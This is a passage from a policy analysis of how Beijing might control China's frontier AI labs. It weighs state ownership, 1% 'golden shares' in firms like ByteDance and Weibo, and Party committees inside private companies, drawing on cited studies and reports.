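In The Cairo Review, Triolo describes a "paradox of control" in which Beijing can force a lab to cooperate but cannot order it to stay at the frontier. A leading lab needs elite engineers, commercial customers, contact with open research and the freedom to try new designs, and privileged access to computing power might not make up for losing these. Triolo sees signs of this worry in Chinese policy documents, which emphasize pay reform, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. The 2025 Private Economy Promotion Law repeats the commitment to support private firms.

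Shares are a large part of what a startup can offer its staff. Suppose a researcher at Lantern, the hypothetical chatbot maker, owns 0.1% of the company, which is worth $5 billion today and might be worth $50 billion in a few years. A state buyout at today's price would pay the researcher $5 million but remove the chance of $50 million. The state could keep the share scheme, but officials would then have to defend using state property to make a few employees very rich.

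State ownership could also make managers more cautious. Li (2025) explains in a doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Reverse Mixed Ownership Restructuring on Listed Private Companies*, that Chinese law requires state investors to preserve and increase the value of their assets, and that their superiors judge them on how well they do so. Li expects managers who fear punishment for failed research to choose safer projects. That would be a serious handicap in AI, where a lab can spend heavily on training a model that turns out badly. A founder with enough votes can accept the loss and try again.

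Researchers can also choose where to work. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* cites estimates that 28% of top AI talent worked in China in 2022, up from 11% in 2019. People who chose China for the work and the rewards might go elsewhere if either got worse.

### Officials who want different things

Companies and experts persuaded the regulator, the CAC, to revise China's first rules for generative AI. Its April 2023 draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, while Baidu and other large companies quietly lobbied for a softer text. The final version, published that July, included many of their suggestions.

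The companies won easier rules partly because Beijing was anxious to catch up after ChatGPT. "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," the title of an analysis by the AI scholar Zhang Linghan, summed up the new mood. But compliance was still a heavy burden, and the companies gained no right to refuse orders.

As the NDRC took on its coordinating role in AI, it promoted a system for checking how new regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence. This system gives it grounds to object when another agency regulates too heavily. Bureaucratic rank affects agencies' budgets and officials' careers, so the CAC and the NDRC have reasons to compete for authority over the labs. An agency that stood to lose influence in a takeover might well oppose it.

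Cities have even more direct interests. Many offer startups vouchers that cover 20–50% of the cost of computing power, and MERICS reports that the most generous, Shenzhen, provides up to 500 million yuan a year across all companies. Hangzhou has used financial support and other incentives to build a group of startups that includes DeepSeek. A city that had helped a lab grow would lose jobs and prestige if Beijing moved the lab's researchers to a national laboratory.

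Rivalry between officials makes a single national project harder to organize, but it does not rule out state ownership, because a city could also become a lab's owner. By Li's count, in March 2024 the state controlled 1,410 of the 5,355 companies listed on mainland exchanges, and local governments controlled 951 of those.

### Looser rules when China is behind

Carnegie's 2025 paper on Chinese AI policy divides the years since 2017 into four periods:

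| Period | How China saw its AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind but catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States, perhaps ahead in some areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Investigations, fines and new rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Well behind after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules that favoured development |
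| From early 2025 | Close to the frontier after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Mixed, with closer supervision of DeepSeek |

In the second period, leaders were confident mainly because Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and other computer vision, and they thought the industry could withstand strict rules. ChatGPT then showed that China was weaker in generative AI, just as growth slowed and the United States restricted chip exports. Beijing responded by regulating companies less strictly. CAC approvals reflect the change. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

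Carnegie also suggests officials may have decided that chatbots are less dangerous than social media. A viral post can reach millions, while a chatbot's unapproved answer about Taiwan reaches one user. But that reasoning applies to censorship, and would give officials little reassurance about a model that could carry out cyberattacks or shift the balance of military power.

The pattern is a reason to expect private ownership only while Beijing thinks China is behind. In the first period the economy grew quickly but there were few rules, which suggests that China's technological position matters more than growth, although one period is weak evidence. If so, the labs would be most likely to face tighter control when one of them caught up with or overtook the Americans. Consistent with this, Beijing undid the sale of Manus and proposed export controls on AI in 2026, when Chinese models were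 about three months behind American ones.

Beijing has usually tightened control over companies without changing who owns them. The measures Carnegie describes from the strictest period include investigations, record fines and, in some cases, board seats for state bodies. Economic cost alone did not stop Beijing from wrecking the private tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars. But Beijing wanted to shrink that industry, and it wants AI to grow.

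### Where the state puts its money

Most direct state support goes to chips. The central government's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, had 139 billion yuan in its first phase, which began in 2014, 204 billion in its second, and 340 billion in its third, which was announced in 2024. By contrast, according to MERICS, Beijing relies on large companies such as Baidu and Huawei for the next layer, the software frameworks that developers use to build models. Model developers get the least direct support. Apart from computing vouchers, the state has mostly helped them indirectly, for example by encouraging open-source software.

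On this view, China needs the state to pay for chip factories because they are expensive, slow to build and exposed to foreign export controls. Beijing has had less reason to get involved in AI models because they have improved quickly with private money and openly published research. MERICS concludes that companies that start with few state connections, such as DeepSeek, are often the most disruptive.

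State investment in chips has had mixed results. It helped build the country's leading memory-chip maker and SMIC, which in mid-2025 was the only Chinese company that could make advanced 7-nanometre chips. But it also backed Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that collapsed. Experienced technology investors told MERICS privately that state capital could bring similar inefficiency to AI. Officials have not allocated computing power especially well either. After companies and local governments rushed to build computing capacity, as much as 80% of the new capacity stood unused.

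However, the state's light support for models may only mean that they have been cheap enough for private investors to fund. Training costs could rise until a lab needs as much state money as a chip factory, and private capital is not always available. Venture investment in Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025, despite DeepSeek's success. The state's talks about a stake in DeepSeek came after MERICS published its report, and they could be an early sign that the state is starting to fund models as it funds chips.

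### State labs and private labs

Private companies have produced the best-known Chinese models. In March 2025, Chinese models held five of the top 20 places on Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote between pairs of unnamed chatbots. DeepSeek's R1 came sixth, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max tenth and a Zhipu model fourteenth. On SuperCLUE, a set of tests in Chinese, R1 came second to an OpenAI model, with models from Alibaba, Tencent and the security company Qihoo 360 not far behind. None of these developers was a state-owned enterprise or state institute, and the seven frontier labs that stand out in late 2026 are also companies or parts of companies.

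The comparison is flawed evidence that the state is bad at building AI, partly because public institutions have other aims. A telecoms company that builds a model to answer its customers' questions has little reason to compete for votes on Chatbot Arena. MERICS also credits academic and state-backed labs with producing much of China's top AI talent and many of its startups. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University, so the private sector's results partly reflect public research.

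Private and state labs also differ in resources. DeepSeek reportedly had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, as well as more advanced ones. In 2025 it judged Huawei's best chip inadequate for training. A state lab that had to use Chinese chips for political reasons could produce a worse model even if its researchers and managers were just as good.

Private failures are also easy to overlook. Dozens of companies joined what people in China called the "battle of a hundred models". By mid-2025, the startup 01.AI had said it would stop training new models, and another, Baichuan, had moved into medical AI. Comparing DeepSeek with a typical state institute is therefore unfair, since DeepSeek is the best of a large group. The record does support the value of having many competitors, which a merger of the leading labs would remove.

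The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if the state bought a successful lab, along with its staff, chips and working habits. Studies of companies that changed hands address that question more directly.

### What happens when the state buys a private company

Two studies contradict the idea that state ownership ruins a business. *Strengthened State Capitalism* (Feng, Johansson and Wang, 2018) covered 115 cases in which control of a listed Chinese company passed from private owners to the state. The companies tended to perform better afterwards, helped by greater market power, subsidies and bank loans. They also paid more tax, spent more on employment and gave more to charity. *Ultimate Control Rights, Nationalization and Firm Performance* (Zhan, 2023) also found that state takeovers raised profitability and labour productivity.

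Better access to loans helps a struggling manufacturer, but it does not show that the company has become more inventive. For an AI lab, the equivalent benefit would be more chips, and the drawback would be slower or less original research.

Li found worse results in a thesis comparing 301 listed private companies in which state shareholders had come to own at least 10% with 301 companies of similar size in the same industries. Its difference-in-differences method measures whether one group changed more than the other after the state invested. Profit as a share of revenue, excluding one-off items, fell by an average of 1.05 over three years relative to the comparison group. The figure is most plausibly in percentage points, although Li labels the measure as a plain ratio. The state-invested companies also took on surplus staff and invested less in new projects, and research spending fell as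 a share of revenue among those that later restructured their assets.

These findings are fragile. When Li measured the change in profit three other ways, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and two of the estimates were positive. Li also counts a 10% stake and a full takeover as the same event, so the study cannot isolate the effect of nationalization.

Short-term profit is a poor measure of success for a company that is investing heavily. Li's main example is Seres, a carmaker in which the state-owned Dongfeng took a stake of about 26% in 2020. Its annual loss grew from 0.9 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.8 billion in 2023. But its research spending more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, and its market value passed 200 billion yuan at the end of 2024. A new owner might consider a lab with similar results a good investment despite its losses.

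The state tends to buy companies in trouble, which is a larger problem for all these studies. Zhan found that takeovers were more likely when a company had performed badly and carried a lot of debt. Some weak companies recover by themselves, which makes the new owner look good, while others keep declining whoever owns them. Comparing similar companies reduces this bias but cannot remove it. Even a perfect study of rescues would be weak evidence about the seizure of a thriving lab whose founder did not want to sell. Most of the 359 companies Li identified with state stakes of this size were also small, with 201 worth between 1 billion and 5 billion yuan and only four worth more than 50 billion.

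Research on companies that left state ownership is more favourable to the private-hands view. Huang, Liu and colleagues, using a method like Li's, found that privatization in China raised productivity, measured as output from a given amount of labour and capital, by 13–15%. Better management seems to explain the gains, which were larger in more competitive industries. Former state firms also produced 26% more patents than current ones, though they still trailed companies that the state had never owned, according to research summarized by ITIF (2019), an American technology policy think tank. But the gains from privatizing a badly run state factory don't show how much a well-run lab would lose under state ownership, since the factory's problems may have taken decades to develop.

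Acquisitions can also help the buyer. *The impact of mergers and acquisitions on technological innovation in state-owned enterprises* (Wu, Guo and Wang, 2025) used data from 2007 to 2019 and found that state firms applied for more patents after buying other companies, especially private ones. The extra patents could have come from the acquired companies' inventors, who might have done better without the takeover. A ministry that wanted to strengthen a weak state AI company might still find the result encouraging.

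These studies give Beijing reason to expect higher costs and weaker management under state ownership, but they do not show that a takeover would wreck a lab. The argument that Beijing will leave the labs in private hands therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers would stay and keep working well under a state takeover.

### Bombs, missiles and passports

An obvious objection is that China's nuclear and missile programmes succeeded under full state ownership, even though the country was poor and had lost Soviet help. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Its scientists did not need shares or the prospect of a stock market listing. Patriotism, prestige and a clear national mission might motivate AI researchers too.

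The weapons programmes had an easier target in one respect, because other countries had already shown that both kinds of bomb worked. They also had no customers to keep and no rival Chinese companies bidding for their staff. AI labs have to keep improving their products as the frontier advances. But their position would be more like that of the weapons programmes if an American lab reached AGI first. Chinese researchers would then know that the goal was achievable, and Beijing might put concentrating resources on it ahead of maintaining many different approaches.

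Beijing can also make it harder for researchers to leave. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly handed in their passports, and officials have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. MERICS notes that the engineers behind DeepSeek's success are mostly young and educated in China. Many of them may therefore have weaker ties abroad than an earlier generation did.

Researchers who cannot travel abroad can still move to another Chinese lab, start a company or put in less effort. If the state took over only DeepSeek, its staff could try to join Moonshot or ByteDance. Officials could block those moves or take over every leading lab, but they would then give up the competition between labs that has helped China catch up. Strict travel limits might also persuade Chinese students abroad to stay there. Passport controls therefore do more to prevent a sudden exodus than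 a gradual decline.

The argument from talent could weaken as AI improves. If AI systems did most of a lab's research, Beijing would need fewer human researchers and more chips. It might still depend on the small group of people who understood how the leading system worked, at least until others learned to run it.

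## How much control a 1% state share gives

Beijing's ability to direct a company it does not own depends partly on the rights it holds inside that company. The best-known rights come with a special management share, a stake of about 1% that English-language writers often call a golden share. Chinese leaders first proposed it as a way for the state to own less.

### From selling companies to buying into them

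The idea comes from a reform decision that the Central Committee adopted on 12 November 2013 (translated in the US-Vietnam Research Center's *Decision of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China*). According to *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies* (Wei 2023), a Wall Street Journal article, the original purpose was to let the state sell its majority holdings in media and other companies to private investors without fully losing control. A provincial government that owned a publishing house, for example, might sell 99% of it and keep 1% with a veto over the choice of chief editor. The publisher would gain private capital, and the Party would keep some control over what it printed.

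The same decision called for government departments to shift from running cultural businesses to regulating them. China Media Project's *What are Xi’s plans for China’s media* (2013) warned against assuming that this would mean less interference.

By 2016 officials were applying the idea to companies that the state had never owned. That May, the media regulator urged large video platforms, including Youku Tudou and Tencent's video service, to sell between 1% and 10% of their shares to state media groups. Global Voices, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, reported that the platforms had about three weeks to sign initial agreements and until July to complete the contracts. The buyers would be able to screen programmes before release and have a say in investments, partnerships and senior appointments. These terms went much further than a typical golden share, which gives its holder a veto but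 no part in daily business.

Xiang Ligang, a telecoms industry commentator, told the state-owned Global Times that the government could not punish video sites every day, or close one whenever it liked, without causing a backlash. As a shareholder, he said, it could object to a programme before the public saw it.

The plan moved slowly. An October 2017 Forbes article, reposted in Climateer Investing's *Control* (2017), reported a push for special management shares in some of China's largest technology companies, including Tencent. Such a stake in a Tencent company first appeared in corporate records six years later. Wei found that the deals had sped up only in the two years before March 2023.

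### The licence behind the share

The state's bargaining power came from licences. The CAC's rules for online news, translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), require a licence for any service that offers the public reporting or comment on politics, the economy, military matters, foreign affairs, other public affairs or sudden incidents. They cover sites that publish or reprint news and platforms where other people post it. An unlicensed service faces an order to stop, which would matter far more to a large app than the accompanying fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan.

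Article 6 requires news services "meeting conditions" to come under a special management share system and leaves the CAC to write the details separately. It does not specify the conditions, the size of the stake or the rights that come with it. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief by a company that sells corporate data, describes the article as an order to all online news services, but it covers only those that meet the conditions.

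This vagueness favours the regulator, because a company has to negotiate with the same agency that issues its licence. Wei writes that selling a stake to a government body that wants one is crucial for staying in business. ByteDance said its main Chinese subsidiary had to accept a special management share to get the licences for its social media apps.

The rules also bar companies with foreign capital from running news services, so an onshore company has to hold the licence. This helps explain why the state takes its share in the onshore company. The rules make the editor-in-chief responsible for all the news a service carries, which helps explain why the state seeks control over that appointment.

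The CAC already had a good deal of control over licensed services before it owned any part of them. A company must file its choice of editor-in-chief with the regulator, and must return to the licensing office if its editor or ownership changes. The share mainly adds a person inside the company who can learn of plans early and object before they go ahead.

### The ByteDance stake

In late 2019, ByteDance agreed to sell the state a special management share, according to Ye, a Reuters reporter, but the sale did not take place until 30 April 2021. The buyer was WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021) lists the buyer's three owners as the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls; China Media Group, the national broadcaster; and the investment arm of Beijing's city government.

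WangTouZhongWen bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, ByteDance's main company in China. NDTV reported that this subsidiary held some of the licences for the news app Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* gives the price as 2 million yuan, or about $309,000. That would value the whole subsidiary at about $31 million, so the state did not pay a market price. ByteDance renamed the subsidiary Beijing Douyin Information Service in early 2022.

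The company's charter, which the Financial Times described in a January 2023 article republished by the NZ Herald, let the state investor, WangTouZhongWen, name one of the subsidiary's three directors. WangTouZhongWen chose Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu had a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers and profit allocation, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors could outvote Wu on some of these matters.

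Wu, the state's director, had much more power over content. The subsidiary needed the director's approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, and the director could also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair. The clause quoted in the article lets the director veto candidates for editor but not install one alone, though the article describes this as a right to appoint the editor.

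The state's 1% share is in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, not in the offshore parent. ByteDance says the subsidiary doesn't own its global operations and has no visibility or input into them. The company had a motive to say this, because American politicians were pressing it over TikTok. But the claim is right about formal ownership, because owning shares in a subsidiary doesn't give the holder a vote in the parent.

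People involved in policy discussions told Wei that the stake was partly meant to give the government an informal say in what happened to TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which Beijing did not want ByteDance to sell or transfer. The dates only partly fit this explanation, because ByteDance had agreed to the stake in late 2019, before President Trump tried to force a sale of TikTok's American business in mid-2020. His attempt could have hastened the deal or changed its terms, but it was not the original reason for it. Beijing also does not need a share to stop a foreign sale, as the Manus case showed.

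### Weibo, Kuaishou, Alibaba and Tencent

The state has taken similar stakes in at least four other internet groups:

| Company and subsidiary | Date | State holder | Stake and price | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo (Beijing Weimeng Technology) | April 2020 | WangTouTongDa, owned by the China Internet Investment Fund | 1% for 10.7 million yuan | One of three directors; veto over certain content matters and certain future financings |
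| Kuaishou (Beijing Kuaishou Technology) | Late 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 1%; price not known | A new director joined; Kuaishou says the holder has no veto |
| Alibaba (Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology) | January 2023 | A company under the CAC's investment fund | 1%; price not known | One director; other rights not known |
| Tencent (Shenzhen Yayue Technology) | October 2023 | Wangtou Zhicheng, owned by the China Internet Investment Fund | 1% for 600,000 yuan | Not known |

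The evidence is best for Weibo, a social network similar to X, because the company describes the state's rights in its own filings. According to Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), four employees own 99% of the onshore subsidiary under the usual VIE contracts, but the state shareholder, which owns the other 1%, is not a party to those contracts. Weibo therefore has no option to buy that 1% and no say in how its owner votes.

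The share is worth little as an investment. It entitles the state holder to 1% of what Weibo's onshore subsidiary distributes to its shareholders. Weibo's contract-controlled companies brought in 86% of its revenue in 2025, but they pass nearly all their economic benefits to another Weibo company, and their service fees came to $652 million that year. The obvious reasons to own the share are therefore the board seat and vetoes that come with it.

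Evidence for the other companies is thinner. Chinese corporate registers list owners, percentages and directors, but Sayari notes that they do not identify a holding as a golden share, so analysts have to look for clues such as a stake of about 1%, a state body further up the chain of ownership and an unexpected new director. Zhou Mo, who joined the board of Alibaba's subsidiary, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official, and Kuaishou's new director has the same name as a former executive at a subsidiary of the Beijing broadcaster. These are probably the same people, but the register is not enough to confirm it.

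Some common claims about golden shares go further than the documents. Ye writes that the shares let the government access online data, but neither Weibo's summary of the state's rights nor the Financial Times account of ByteDance's charter mentions this. Weibo's summary only gives examples, so the state may have rights that the company does not describe.

Companies appear to bargain over who will hold the share. Kuaishou's went to a broadcaster in its home city, and executives at the streaming service Bilibili wanted a Shanghai body to take theirs. Tencent pushed for a government entity from Shenzhen, where it has its headquarters, but the CAC's fund in Beijing got the share. If Tencent, one of China's largest companies, could not choose its 1% shareholder, a young AI lab probably could not either, at least if it needed a licence.

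### Censorship or a foothold

These stakes can be read as a tool for censorship. The holders are companies tied to the internet regulator or to broadcasters, and the strongest known rights concern content. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, although its plan for video platforms also gave state groups a say in investments and partnerships. The Alibaba stake supports this reading more clearly. People involved told the Financial Times that its purpose was tighter control over content at the video service Youku and the browser UCWeb. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* places the stake in Alibaba's culture and entertainment arm, which made up about 4% of the group's revenue. If Beijing had mainly wanted influence over Alibaba's technology or profits, the company's cloud or shopping business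 would have been a better choice.

The other reading is that the share gives the state a foothold for wider control. In 2016 the exiled economist He Qinglian predicted that such shares would effectively nationalize private companies in strategic areas. Weibo's state shareholder can veto certain financings, a power with little direct connection to censorship. ByteDance's charter gave the state's director a vote on investments and executives. Wei reported that by March 2023 the director came from the CAC bureau responsible for data security and algorithms, work much closer to ByteDance's core technology than supervising online comments.

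How state directors have used their powers would be better evidence of control than the powers themselves, but little of this is public. Angela Huyue Zhang, the law professor who developed the platform theory, told Global Finance that the stakes in ByteDance and in Sina, Weibo's parent, had enabled the government to veto important corporate decisions, but she gave no example of a veto. The accounts by Wei, Ye and the Financial Times also contain no case of a state director casting a veto or a deciding vote.

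This lack of public reports is only weak evidence that the directors are passive, because private companies do not publish their board minutes and managers who expect a veto will usually drop a proposal before a vote. But it also means that confident claims about the share's power depend mostly on charters and unnamed sources.

If the 1% share were the first step towards a takeover, the state should sometimes buy more. Weibo reported the same 1% holding and the same single seat on a board of three in its 2021 Hong Kong listing document and in its annual report of April 2026. The state therefore did not increase its stake or its board seats there in six years, even during the crackdown on technology companies. Weibo is only one company, and it makes little technology that Beijing would want to own, but its record suggests that the share is not a step towards a takeover.

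Beijing could still value a 1% stake as an option to take more control later. In a crisis, a state body that was already a registered shareholder would know the company's plans and might find it easier to buy more shares. But most of the work of a takeover would remain, because other shareholders would still own the remaining 99%.

### Whether the AI labs have one

Three of the seven Chinese frontier labs belong to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the state has bought a share of this kind in a subsidiary of each group. Reports link ByteDance's subsidiary to Douyin and Toutiao, not to the Doubao chatbot, and Alibaba's to video and a web browser, not to the Qwen models. Saying that the state has a golden share in Qwen or Doubao would therefore be misleading, though a board seat elsewhere in the group may give it some informal influence.

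None of the known special management shares is in DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. Outsiders could have missed one, because registers do not label them and ByteDance's did not appear until about a year and a half after the company agreed to it. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has a small voting stake in DeepSeek, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists powerful state-backed institutions among the investors in a funding round of nearly $16 billion. But a stake with votes in proportion to the money invested is not a special management share. Jiang (2026) also reports, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that DeepSeek's first round left its founder, Liang Wenfeng, firmly in charge.

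It is unclear whether the 2017 news rules cover chatbot makers. The rules do not mention AI, but they apply to services that deliver news through websites, apps, messaging tools and "other such methods". A chatbot that summarizes press reports about a flood could count as reprinting news or commenting on a sudden incident. A model that writes computer code would not, and publishing a model's weights would be hard to treat as a news service. Even a chatbot maker that needed a news licence would have to sell a share only if it met conditions that Article 6 leaves undefined.

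The CAC has little need to stretch these rules, because it already regulates public chatbots under the generative AI measures of July 2023. But it could ask for a share in return for some other approval, as officials have done with online media companies since 2016.

If the CAC's fund bought 1% of Lantern Beijing, the onshore half of the hypothetical chatbot maker, on the same terms as its stake in Weibo, the director it appointed could block some decisions about what the chatbot says and some attempts to raise money onshore. The director could not make Lantern give its chips to a national project or train a model for the security services, because those proposals would need a second vote on a board of three. If Lantern's researchers worked for the consulting firm that Lantern Cayman owns, this board would not make decisions about their jobs. The other two directors might still agree to whatever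 the state's director asked, because the CAC could take their chatbot off the market.

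## What party committees do inside private companies

The Party also has organizations inside companies in which the state owns no stake. A company's party organization is made up of employees who belong to the Party, and is called a party committee if it is large or a party branch if it is smaller. The organization holds no shares, and in a private company it has no automatic seat on the board.

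### Powers on paper

The Party constitution, in the English text published by China Daily (2023), requires a Party organization in any enterprise with three or more full Party members. Article 18 of the Company Law, as revised in 2023, also provides for Party organizations in companies and requires each company to give them the "necessary conditions" for their activities. In practice that tends to mean a room, some working time and a small budget. A founder therefore cannot lawfully refuse to have a branch, but the law gives the branch no vote on company decisions.

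The organization's powers depend mainly on who owns the company:

| Matter | State-owned enterprise | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Major business decisions | The Party committee discusses and decides them | No formal role |
| Party policy | The committee ensures that the company follows it | The organization implements it |
| Compliance with the law | The organization ensures that staff obey it | The organization guides and oversees the company's compliance |
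| Staff | Leads political work and the trade union | Leads the trade union and promotes unity |

If a state telecoms company wanted to build an AI model, its Party committee would normally consider the plan before the board did. At Lantern, the hypothetical chatbot maker, the board could approve the same plan and tell the Party branch afterwards. If the state bought control of Lantern, the company's Party organization would probably gain a say in major decisions.

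Party leaders have sometimes hinted at a larger role for the Party in private companies. In September 2020 the Central Committee's General Office issued guidance on "united front" work with private businesspeople, part of the Party's effort to win over influential people outside the Party. The guidance called for stronger Party leadership of the private sector and for a core of businesspeople the Party could rely on at important moments. It also encouraged private companies to explore a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics", a phrase that in state firms is associated with giving the Party committee a role in decisions. But it did not give Party organizations in private companies the right to review decisions before the board does.

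Party discipline matters more than these formal powers if Beijing wants to give orders. The Party constitution requires members to carry out the Party's decisions, and lower Party organizations to carry out those of higher ones even when they disagree. A higher body must approve the election of a branch's secretary and can transfer or appoint the branch's leaders when it considers this necessary.

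If the Party committee of Lantern's district told the company's branch that Lantern should lend half its chips to a national project, the branch would have to pass on the request and argue for it. Only a chief executive who was a Party member would be personally bound by the decision, and could face a warning or even expulsion from the Party for ignoring it. Party rules would not oblige Lantern itself to hand over anything. But whether or not Lantern had a branch, the state could still put pressure on it through its licences, and the intelligence law would still require it to help the security services.

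### Counting the organizations

Companies in China had 1.692 million Party organizations at the end of 2025, according to the *Statistical Bulletin* (2026) of the Party's Central Organization Department. That was up from about 1.6 million a year earlier, according to Xinhua figures translated by Chinascope. The total combines state and private companies, so it does not show how many private companies have a Party organization.

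The bulletin also counts Party organizations instead of companies. Its national total of 5.431 million is the sum of committees, general branches and branches, so a company with one committee and five branches appears to count six times. Several small companies can also share one branch. In a district of Ningbo, an eastern port city, the online exporters have a single Party committee for their industry. The committee's secretary told People's Daily, in *Party Building Plus Business* (2026), that the district had chosen not to set up branches company by company.

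The Party reported that at the end of 2017 it had organizations in 1.877 million non-state companies, or 73.1% of the total. That implies a total of about 2.6 million companies, but China had more than 20 million registered private companies. The Party evidently left most small firms out of the total, so the common claim that three-quarters of private companies have a Party organization is wrong.

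Officials disagree about how complete the coverage is. According to the bulletin, essentially every workplace that should have a Party organization has one. But in *Strengthening the Party's Appeal, Cohesion and Influence in Emerging Fields*, Wu Hansheng (2026) writes that the Party's reach in new kinds of business and social organization is not complete or effective enough. In 2023, Wu became the first head of the Party's Society Work Department, which guides this work, and so had some reason to stress how much remained to be done.

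Local records support Wu's more modest assessment. When officials in Tongzhou, a district of Beijing, checked a list of 2,618 private companies, they found that 228 had moved away, closed or lost their registration. *Beijing's Tongzhou District Improves Party Coverage in Emerging Fields* (Tong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the district was trying to move 1,106 existing Party organizations from being "set up" to "running". It sent part-time instructors, each responsible for up to 15 organizations, and had experienced Party workers teach new secretaries how to hold routine meetings. Branches that need this basic training are unlikely to be directing company strategy.

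### Rewriting company charters

In 2015 the Party began requiring state companies to write its role into their charters. A model text included a clause under which the Party committee would discuss major decisions before the board did. Lin and Milhaupt (2021) studied how companies responded in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*. Their sample was every listed Chinese company outside finance from 2015 to 2018, according to their summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI).

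About 10% of the state companies had not complied with the mandatory policy by the end of 2018. Nearly 6% of the private companies adopted some of the clauses, although the policy did not apply to them. Before looking at the data, Lin and Milhaupt reasoned that few or no private companies would adopt the clauses if they were insulated from the political influence that state companies face. The rival hypothesis was that private companies that had political connections or depended on the state would adopt them voluntarily.

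The results give some support to the rival hypothesis. Private companies were most likely to change their charters if they had politically connected directors or chief executives, according to *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Such leaders may have wanted to display loyalty, or officials may have found them easier to persuade. It is hard to tell from the study which explanation is right. About 94% of private companies did not change their charters, which would be surprising if the Party had been pressing all of them to give it a formal role.

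Some state companies gave their Party committee real authority, while others made token changes to their charters. Among companies that responded to the policy, 99% adopted a statement that they would follow the Party constitution, so the statement is almost no evidence of who makes decisions. A clause in an AI lab's charter requiring the Party committee to discuss decisions before the board does would be much more significant.

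The findings are old and probably have little direct bearing on the frontier labs. Alibaba and Tencent were listed outside the mainland, ByteDance had not listed at all, and DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist. The policy also came before the 2020 guidance, which might have led more private companies to change their charters.

A company can amend its charter without changing what it does. Ma Lianfu, Wang Yuanfang and Shen Xiaoxiu (2013) studied the behaviour of listed state companies and found more surplus staff and lower executive pay where members of the Party committee also held posts on the board or in management. If the same happened in a frontier lab, the lab could have trouble paying enough to keep its best people. But the companies in the study already belonged to the state, and their Party committees had a recognized role in decisions, so the result is better evidence of what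 could follow a state takeover than of what Party branches do in private labs now.

### A Party committee that discussed an AI model

*People's Daily* gives an unusually specific example from Transn, a language-technology company in Wuhan. In 2022 the company was deciding whether to build on another developer's AI model or create its own from scratch. Its Party committee met several times and repeatedly asked members for their views before the company chose to create its own. Nine of the 13 people on the development team were Party members, and some of them signed pledges to take on the hardest technical problems. The company released the model, Rendu, in 2024.

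This goes well beyond the formal role of a Party organization in a private company, because the committee discussed one of the most important technical decisions the company could make. The choice matched the official preference for technology that is "self-reliant and controllable". But the committee's secretary, Fu Qiang, is also a company vice president, and the account mentions no disagreement between the committee and the managers. They may have been largely the same people, and the discussion in effect a management meeting. *People's Daily* is the Party's own newspaper and was presenting Transn as a success, so it had a reason to credit the committee with a decision that management might have made anyway.

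The Ningbo committee works more like a trade association. Its seven members own or head leading companies in the industry, and its monthly meetings include customs officers, tax officials and universities. When a foreign buyer abandoned an order from a local toolmaker, the industry association found another buyer, and the committee later helped the company move into electric garden tools. Companies have good commercial reasons to take part in a Party organization like this, even if they care little about its politics.

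### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

ByteDance had a Party committee by 2017, but in April 2018 the media regulator still ordered it to shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos, because of vulgar content. The next day ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology saying that the company's product had gone down the wrong path. He promised to strengthen Party building, teach employees about socialist values, give more prominence to official media and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

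The apology shows that ByteDance's founder thought a stronger Party organization would please the authorities. But the order had come from a regulator, and the existing Party committee had not prevented the problem. The promise to hire 4,000 more reviewers also more obviously affected what users saw than any promise about Party work. Because the company's Party secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also its editor-in-chief, with real authority over content, it is hard to tell which decisions were the Party committee's.

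Alibaba and Tencent have had Party committees for more than a decade. *People's Daily* revealed in 2018 that Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma is a Party member, but he still publicly criticized financial regulators in a 2020 speech. Regulators, not Alibaba's Party committee, then stopped Ant Group's listing. Ma's speech suggests that Party organizations do not give Beijing reliable control over founders.

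Any company in China with three Party members is supposed to have a Party organization, so the existence of one reveals little about control. American critics sometimes treat it as a warning sign nonetheless. A letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott, includes a table that marks Tencent's music-streaming company as having a Party branch. The letter describes the companies it covers as high-risk and accuses them of faults such as "hidden Party control mechanisms".

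### The startups

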